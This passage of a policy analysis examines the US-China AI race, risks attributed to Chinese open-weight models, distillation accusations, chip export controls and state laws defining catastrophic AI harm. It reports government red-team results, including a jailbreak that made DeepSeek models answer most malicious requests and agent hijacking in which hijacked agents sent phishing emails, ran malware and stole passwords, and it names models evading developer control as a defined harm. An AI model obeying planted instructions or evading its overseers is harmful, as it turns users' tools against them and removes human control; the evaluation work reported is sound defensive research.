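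China's leaders also talk about a race. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping urged Communist Party officials to master advanced chips and foundational software, and warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". Chinese diplomats accuse an unnamed developed country of seeking "technological hegemony". Abiri argues that each government avoids binding limits for fear that they would restrain it more than its rival. If he is right, China refuses to restrain itself partly in response to American policy, and the United States would have to propose a limit to learn whether China would accept it.

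### What a lead would be worth

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the United States and China are in a race, but argues that deregulating to win it would not make a country safer. He calls this plan to win first and fix problems later the "Regulation Sacrifice." Rivals would obtain the same capabilities within months, he says, while the dangers of a model built without safeguards would remain. He expects cyberattacks and disinformation first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody could control.

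Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, based this case on published reports and legal scholarship and took no measurements of his own. Gaps in the evidence on bioweapons limit the biological part of his case, and his claims about uncontrollable systems are forecasts. He has good grounds for saying the benefits of deregulation are unproven, but he goes further and says the evidence shows deregulation would make countries less safe.

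People who believe in the race can reasonably reply that even if leads last only months, a few months could be decisive if they came at the right time. Anthropic told the White House that AI as capable as a Nobel Prize winner in most fields might arrive by late 2026 or 2027. The first country to have such systems could use them to find flaws in an enemy's networks, or to build better AI and turn a short lead into a long one. A country could pass a safety law later, but if it fell behind at that moment, it might never get another chance to lead. Abiri himself allows that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

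This reply depends on AI progress speeding up further progress, so that a short lead grows, and on the leader keeping its models secret. Anthropic warned that the theft of even one frontier model could undermine the whole system of export controls, because the thief would get the results of computing power that the controls were meant to deny. Someone who takes the race seriously therefore has a strong reason to support mandatory security standards for AI companies, even if they slow research a little. The reply is a better argument for choosing rules that cause little delay than for having no rules.

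### The laboratory heads change their tune

Abiri quotes Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate that a pause in American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to host evaluators. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, wrote that "Dario is right".

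The calls count against the race argument because they came from people who knew how close the competition was and whose companies would lose sales by slowing down. But not all of the men had agreed to a slowdown. Anthropic acted alone only on the evaluators, which need not delay anything, and left the speed of progress to be coordinated with others. This fits the belief that whoever slows down alone will lose. A shared limit could also benefit the leading companies by making it harder for others to catch up.

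Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has been trying to catch up, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat. Trump said more bluntly in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News and the Associated Press reported.

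## The case against Chinese AI models

In the race argument, a strong Chinese model is a threat because it might overtake American ones. Officials and American AI companies also argue that Chinese models are dangerous to use, or to have in circulation, regardless of which country is ahead. They tend to make four claims together: that user data reaches the Chinese state, that developers have censored or tampered with the models, that safeguards against misuse are weak, and that Chinese companies copied their models' abilities from American ones.

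DeepSeek's app sends every question a user asks to the company's servers. But if a business downloads DeepSeek's open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, DeepSeek cannot see the questions.

### Where the data goes

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published in April 2025, that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China over infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier. DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it stores data in China, where the law requires companies to help the intelligence services. The Chinese state could therefore probably obtain the data, though the committee did not show that it had done so.

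This concern applies to DeepSeek's app and other services it runs itself, but not to weights running on an American company's server. According to Gioino, the food delivery company DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that DoorDash also accepts only secure file formats and treats the models' output as untrusted. A downloaded model could still leak data, for example through malicious code hidden in its file, and these precautions help against that. Sam Bresnick, the Georgetown researcher, worries more about start-ups that put sensitive data into foreign models with less scrutiny.

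### Censored answers and insecure code

CAISI published the best-known test of political bias on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Users can't infer from that ratio how often to expect such an answer.

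The evaluation also had a political purpose. Trump's AI Action Plan had required CAISI to assess "adversary" AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI named the models it tested and used some public benchmarks, so other researchers can check part of the work.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws more often when told that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The share of code with such a flaw rose to 27.2%, from about 19% when the requests contained nothing political. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's website can't explain the difference. CrowdStrike doubted that DeepSeek had set out to sabotage code, and suspected a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese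 Communist Party's line.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The committees found that the models' behaviour and security can differ from those of other models "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Uren calls this claim "a bit handwavy", since any AI system might have flaws that are hard to detect. CrowdStrike's result gives the committees some support, because a tester who never mentioned Tibet would have missed the effect, but one effect measured in one model is weak grounds for suspecting every Chinese model of hidden faults.

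### Weak safeguards

Amodei said in a February 2025 podcast interview that DeepSeek's model was worse at withholding information useful for biological weapons than any other model Anthropic had tested. He added that he did not think the model was dangerous in this way yet. Anthropic did not publish the test, so outsiders could not check the comparison or see which questions the model had answered.

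CAISI's evaluation later that year tested three DeepSeek models with a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. The most secure of the three responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

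A newer Chinese model, the open-weight GLM-5.2, did much better. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released it in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked against it, and it resisted CAISI's own automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to turn software flaws into working exploits and stated no malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were accurate, so the result doesn't show that they would have helped anyone.

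The comparison was partly between open and closed products. In its safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, including any filters their developers had added, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights. It did not test Z.ai's hosted service, which might block more. The 2025 comparison included one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, so openness may not explain the whole gap that year. The House committees estimated that stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power.

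The danger of a missing safeguard depends on what the model can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports British and American government tests of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It completed the British institute's 32-step network attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing. The best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

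That gap may have closed quickly. House Homeland Security Committee investigators cite an unnamed American developer, which reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They also cite public reports that someone broke into several South Korean banks in late September and early October using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are better evidence of danger than a benchmark result, but they don't show whether the attacker would have failed with a different model.

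### How distillation works

A developer can copy an ability from a rival's stronger model without having its weights. The developer chooses a skill, such as writing software, and prepares thousands of prompts that call for it. It sends them to the rival's model and collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. After discarding the bad answers, it trains its own weaker model to produce similar answers to the same prompts. With enough varied examples, that model also gets better at problems that were not in the set.

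The stronger model can also grade the weaker model's attempts at a task, and the developer then uses the grades as rewards in further training. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude this way. It said that DeepSeek had also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers, and to suggest uncontroversial replies to questions about dissidents and Party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably used the replies to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

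Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. It objected to the Chinese companies distilling Claude because it does not sell Claude in China, and because they had used fraudulent accounts and broken its terms of service.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. According to Just Security, OpenAI made its own accusation about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee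 the same month.

None of the three companies had publicly responded to Anthropic when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of a larger distillation campaign. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that the campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts in about six weeks.

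Anthropic based its February accusations on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It said some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs. Its counts also depend on telling copiers from ordinary customers, which is hard because both may come through the same reseller. Uren describes a Chinese grey market in which resellers offer Claude to students, programmers and hobbyists for 70 to 90% below the official price. Some resellers also sell logs of their customers' conversations to model developers, so a Chinese company might train on Claude's answers without opening any accounts.

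The US government supported the accusations in September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three named in February. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies listed which American models each company had allegedly copied, 18 in Moonshot's case. The agencies also said the Chinese government was likely aware of the copying, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Their support makes the accusations harder to dismiss as one company's complaint about its rivals, though the agencies probably drew on the American companies' own records.

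The evidence that large-scale distillation took place is fairly strong, but nobody has measured how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from it. The House committees say "much" of it, and the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. In one prominent case, Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot in July of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the Commerce Department forced Fable offline on 12 June, days after its release, and that access returned on 1 July. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, when Fable had been on sale for only about three weeks in total. Moonshot may have had time to polish a model with Fable's answers, but it is unlikely to have got most of K3's abilities from them.

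Anthropic also used the accusations to defend export controls on chips. It argued that Chinese progress was not evidence that the controls had failed, because it depended partly on copying, and copying at scale requires advanced chips. That may be true, but by this reasoning both Chinese success and Chinese failure would support the controls. Anthropic did not estimate how far the Chinese companies would have got without copying, which the argument needs.

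American developers that object to unlicensed training on their models' output will find it harder to defend their own unlicensed training on other people's work. OpenAI, for example, defends training on copyrighted work without permission. The cases differ in that the Chinese companies allegedly lied to get access.

### Bans, and measures against distillation

Governments acted first on the claim about data. Texas banned DeepSeek from state-owned devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. A Department of Homeland Security order has since excluded DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

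The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would go further. It would require the government to keep a list of AI systems from China and other adversaries, and bar federal agencies from using them except for purposes such as research and testing. In November 2026 the two Republican chairmen behind the joint House report, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, were still asking for such a ban. Their nonbinding recommendations would also keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from buying them. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The two men will therefore lose their chairs in January, when every unpassed bill also lapses.

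A procurement ban makes sense as protection for the buyer, since an agency puts itself at risk by using a model that strangers can easily hijack or that writes worse code for some customers. But neither a ban nor blacklisting the developer does much to stop criminals from using a Chinese model, because they can download it anyway. Americans downloaded GLM-5.2 even though, as the committees note, its developer Zhipu was already on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named on it.

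The Trump administration has threatened more action than it has taken. In April 2026 the White House promised to share information with companies and to "explore" ways of holding distillers accountable. In June Reuters reported that more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were due to join the Entity List, but Uren says the administration held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July. In November the administration was considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

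In Congress, the main proposal against distillation would change antitrust law. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that its members had not discussed how to counter distillation because they feared an antitrust case. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which members of both parties introduced on 23 July, would protect companies that share information about distillation and other listed security risks. It would also let them agree to delay a release if they first notified the Justice Department and could prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address those risks.

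Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who helped develop the proposal, argues that one company can't solve the problem alone. If several companies have similar models, a Chinese developer can copy whichever is easiest to reach. That is a good reason for the companies to cooperate, but antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to limit supply, so much would depend on how closely the Justice Department examined each delay. Uren doubts that anything short of a complete ban on access would achieve much, because the grey market is profitable and adapts.

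### The dispute over open weights

OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to support bans on certain Chinese models in the United States and allied countries. OpenAI and Anthropic would both gain from such restrictions, but companies that favour open release have interests too. Nvidia publishes open models and sells the chips needed to run them, and Meta released another open model in August 2026.

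The commercial stakes have grown. Uren cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, showing that 60% of American usage in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figures cover only one company's customers and leave out models that businesses run on their own servers. The House committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones per token, the unit of text that AI companies charge for. In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Both findings can be right, because a model with a higher price per token may cost less overall if it needs fewer tokens to finish a task. Prices and models have also changed since 2025.

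Anthropic warns that if Chinese companies openly release models distilled from American ones, dangerous abilities will spread "beyond any single government's control".

Open-model advocates reply that limits on American releases would leave users with Chinese ones. Bresnick thinks the leading American companies' closed approach doesn't serve the wider industry, and that the United States has to compete on openness and cost. Garbarino and Moolenaar partly agree, since their first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. The White House has also defended open weights. When Kratsios condemned covert copying, he also called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that in September Congress advanced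 a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

An American open-weight model would address complaints about Chinese censorship and dependence on Beijing, but not the complaint about misuse, because people could strip its safeguards just as easily and Chinese developers could build on it without distillation. In terms of marginal risk, the case for American open release is strongest for models that match the Chinese ones and weakest for those at the frontier.

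China may itself restrict American access to its models. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed export controls on advanced AI, with thresholds that include 10^26 computing operations and two trillion parameters, according to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Copies that Americans already have would keep working, but their owners might not get the next version. The draft exempts access through apps and other online services. If it becomes final unchanged, Americans could lose access to downloadable versions of the best Chinese models but keep the hosted ones, which send users' data to China.

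## The lobbying over chip exports

Chips are easier to control than models. Anyone can copy a file of weights, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced processors, which a government can stop at a border. Few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC depends on machines from suppliers such as ASML in the Netherlands. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

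Supporters of the restrictions argue that Chinese developers are short of computing power, so withholding chips preserves the American lead and keeps the technology from China's military. Anthropic and many members of Congress in both parties take this view. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January 2026 that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell there freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). In an April statement from the House Intelligence Committee (2026), he and that committee's chairman said export controls had "strengthened America's advantage in the AI Arms Race". They had just attended a classified briefing, so the public can't check their evidence.

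Nvidia and parts of the Trump administration reply that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. They argue that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep writing software for them, and that companies such as Huawei will then earn less to spend on catching up. A former congressman cites a precedent in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts.

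Both arguments could be right over different periods. Withholding chips might slow Chinese developers for several years and still leave Huawei a stronger competitor afterwards. The choice would then depend on a forecast of how soon AI will become decisive for national power.

Nvidia's and Anthropic's positions match their commercial interests. Nvidia once held about 95% of China's market for advanced chips and earned 13% of its revenue there, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that China's AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that would use the chips, and it loses no sales from a ban.

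### From "tall tales" to the H200

Anthropic and Nvidia quarrelled in public over chip exports in the spring of 2025. Anthropic had asked the White House for tighter chip controls in March. On 30 April it defended the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation from Biden's last days in office that would have extended chip export licensing to most of the world. Anthropic said smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed others with live lobsters. Nvidia answered that American companies should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about people smuggling large, delicate electronics. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

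Nvidia won again at the end of the year, this time against the GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had proposed the act, which would have let American customers buy AI chips before Chinese customers could. This would have helped American AI developers, who compete with Chinese customers for scarce chips. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got the measure removed from the annual defence bill. Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it.

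In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the Treasury taking 25% of each sale. The H200 performs about six times as well as the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The administration argued that the chips were generations behind the latest technology, Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports. That overstated the gap, since the Blackwell chips Nvidia was then selling were one generation ahead.

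In January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began reviewing applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Sellers could send China no more than half as many chips as they shipped to customers in the United States, buyers needed procedures for screening their own customers, and an independent laboratory had to test the chips in the United States. The cap was loose because it would rise with Nvidia's American sales. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Two senior Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, objected that the Justice Department had recently called H200s "integral to modern military applications", according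 to Meeks's office.

### What the licensing records show

Export licences are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Mast used a power in the export-control law to publish the records for China. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies had asked to send more than 3.4 million AI chips there, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, about a quarter. The records mark the approved orders as "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

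In late February, a Commerce official had told Congress that, as far as he knew, the department had not yet approved any H200 sales to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China*. If he was right, the department approved every H200 in the records within three months.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to companies the Pentagon links to the Chinese military, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). His percentage is right for the approvals, since Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together account for 272,000 chips, or 31%. But the records don't show that any had been sent, so they are better evidence of what the administration was willing to allow than of what China received. The Pentagon also added some of the approved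 buyers to its list only after they had got their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had shipped to China, and ByteDance and Tencent later received about 10,000 each. The Chinese government was now the main obstacle to deliveries. Its planning agency must approve every purchase and wants most of the chips kept in Hong Kong, where companies can't find data centres to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

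Sales were nonetheless growing by the autumn. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed sales of H200-generation data-centre chips to Chinese customers in the three months to 25 October. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, and according to Financial Express it has not publicly explained why.

### How short of chips China is

A leaked transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, supports the case for withholding chips if it is genuine. In it, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, tells investors in May 2026 that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and got 16,000. He says he expects the shortage to last about three years. Tom's Hardware also reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia's, keeping Huawei's for running finished models. Chinese developers may therefore lack good training chips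 even when they can get domestic ones.

Nvidia's side can cite the rapid growth of Chinese output. The former congressman writes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. According to the transcript, Huawei's capacity for the whole of 2026 is roughly 750,000. These figures are hard to reconcile and may count different chips. By either figure, the American chips that the Commerce Department approved would have been a very large addition to China's supply.

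American controls may not have caused Huawei's growth, because the Chinese government has its own reasons to favour domestic chips. It summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, and held up H200 purchases after Washington had permitted them. This resistance is the main weakness in the argument for selling, because Nvidia can't keep Chinese developers dependent on its chips if their government won't let them buy many. But the government did let some H200s in, which suggests that Chinese developers still need them.

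### Smuggled and rented chips

Withholding chips works only if they stay out of China. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China and elsewhere. On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly taken part and blamed resale by "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). His admission supports Anthropic's general point from 2025 that chips were being smuggled, though not its claim about lobsters, and does not show how many chips get through.

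Chinese companies could also rent computing power from chips they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*. The Commerce Department seemed to tolerate this until 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. Sellers now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Clusters that train frontier models use far more.

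The rule also requires licences for shipments to those four countries and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So the administration formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and restored part of its geographic reach in the same document. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, has since cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

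The rule's legal basis is open to question. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It also supported a bill to give it power over such rentals, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. It now maintains that a 2023 rule had already banned such rentals to Chinese companies. The department's announcement, BIS (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split within the government.

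### The Nvidia affair

On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November but has said he does not believe she was a spy. He resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied directors, according to Lau and colleagues.

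Megaspeed matters more to export policy than the relationship does, because the Justice Department is investigating whether the company smuggled Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025 after inspections of some shipments were blocked. But that November, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, he testified that he learned of the listing only "sometime later" and that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

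Senators are also asking why the government did not act sooner. The Times reported that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, and that the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and it put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. As of early December, nobody had publicly shown that the relationship influenced a licence or a shipment.

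### The defence bill

The affair gave new force to three bills that Nvidia's critics had been promoting for months. Shortly before the 3 December hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the bills to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. At the hearing, he said the parties were "of one mind" on national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

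Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, and his committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The original bill would have required the Commerce Department to give Congress 30 days' notice before approving certain chip exports. Congress could have blocked an export only by enacting a joint resolution, which a president can veto.

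The stricter version now headed for the defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues described the ban in a slightly earlier draft as permanent. The ban would not by itself end the H200 sales Trump approved in 2025, because the H200 is less advanced than Blackwell. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the ban would mostly turn his stated policy into law.

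The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad, by location or inventory checks. The chip industry's trade association has called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia weakened that objection on 30 November, when it said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia software that can track chips' locations for government audits.

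The MATCH Act would further restrict the chipmaking machines that companies such as ASML can sell to China. It partly addresses the complaint that withholding chips helps Huawei, because Huawei's suppliers need those machines to expand. But the restrictions depend on foreign companies, and ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The bill would require American officials to negotiate with allies before applying controls to foreign firms. Negotiators have softened one provision so that foreign companies would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China, rather than being banned outright from doing so.

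As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text of the defence bill. Eastland notes that Congress has passed one every year for the last half century, which gives the three measures a much better chance than they would have as separate bills in the last weeks of this Congress.

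## How enacted laws define catastrophic harm

California, New York and Illinois passed laws responding to warnings about AI misuse while Congress was still debating chips. Their legislators had to decide how many people must be hurt, how much property must be lost, and what a model must have done for an event to count as a catastrophe. Those choices determine which dangers a developer has to plan for and which incidents it has to report.

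### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version focused on "hazardous capabilities". A model had one if people could use it to cause certain large harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without such a model. This test of marginal risk would have been hard to apply, as the 2025 laboratory trial showed.

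The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), replaced that test with a list of "critical harms". The first was the creation or use of a CBRN weapon that caused mass casualties. The second was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, if the model carried out the attack or gave "precise instructions" for it. The list also covered crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, if they caused harm on the same scale, and other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill gave no number for mass casualties. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without such a model.

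SB 1047 would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations in training and cost over $100 million to train, and to some modified versions of them. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

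Wiener amended the bill in August 2024 after industry objections, and called it a "reasonable, light-touch bill", according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI still opposed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of their importance to national security, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener answered that Congress had not acted, that the bill would cover any developer doing business in California wherever it was based, and that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions.

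OpenAI had a point about expertise, since a state attorney general has no access to classified intelligence about weapons programmes. But in 2024 no federal law required developers to test their models, so leaving the matter to the federal government would have kept testing voluntary for the time being.

Anthropic's position was closer to the middle. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to remove provisions allowing enforcement before any harm had occurred, although Amodei had asked the Senate a year earlier for tests that a model must pass before release. After the August amendments, which met some of Anthropic's requests, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he was not certain.

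The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, arguing that it would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models and so discourage open release. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, had complained to Wiener that the bill focused on extreme scenarios and largely ignored already observable harms, such as discrimination and faked sexual images.

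Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for important decisions. He said California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing, and did not accept OpenAI's view that the issue should be left to the federal government.

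His first objection applies to the specialised biology models that scientists have warned about. His second applies more to discrimination than to weapons, because a hiring tool does harm only if an employer uses it, while a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is dangerous however its other customers use it.

### The text that three states adopted

Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. In his signing statement, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

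The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or the equivalent of murder, assault, extortion or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

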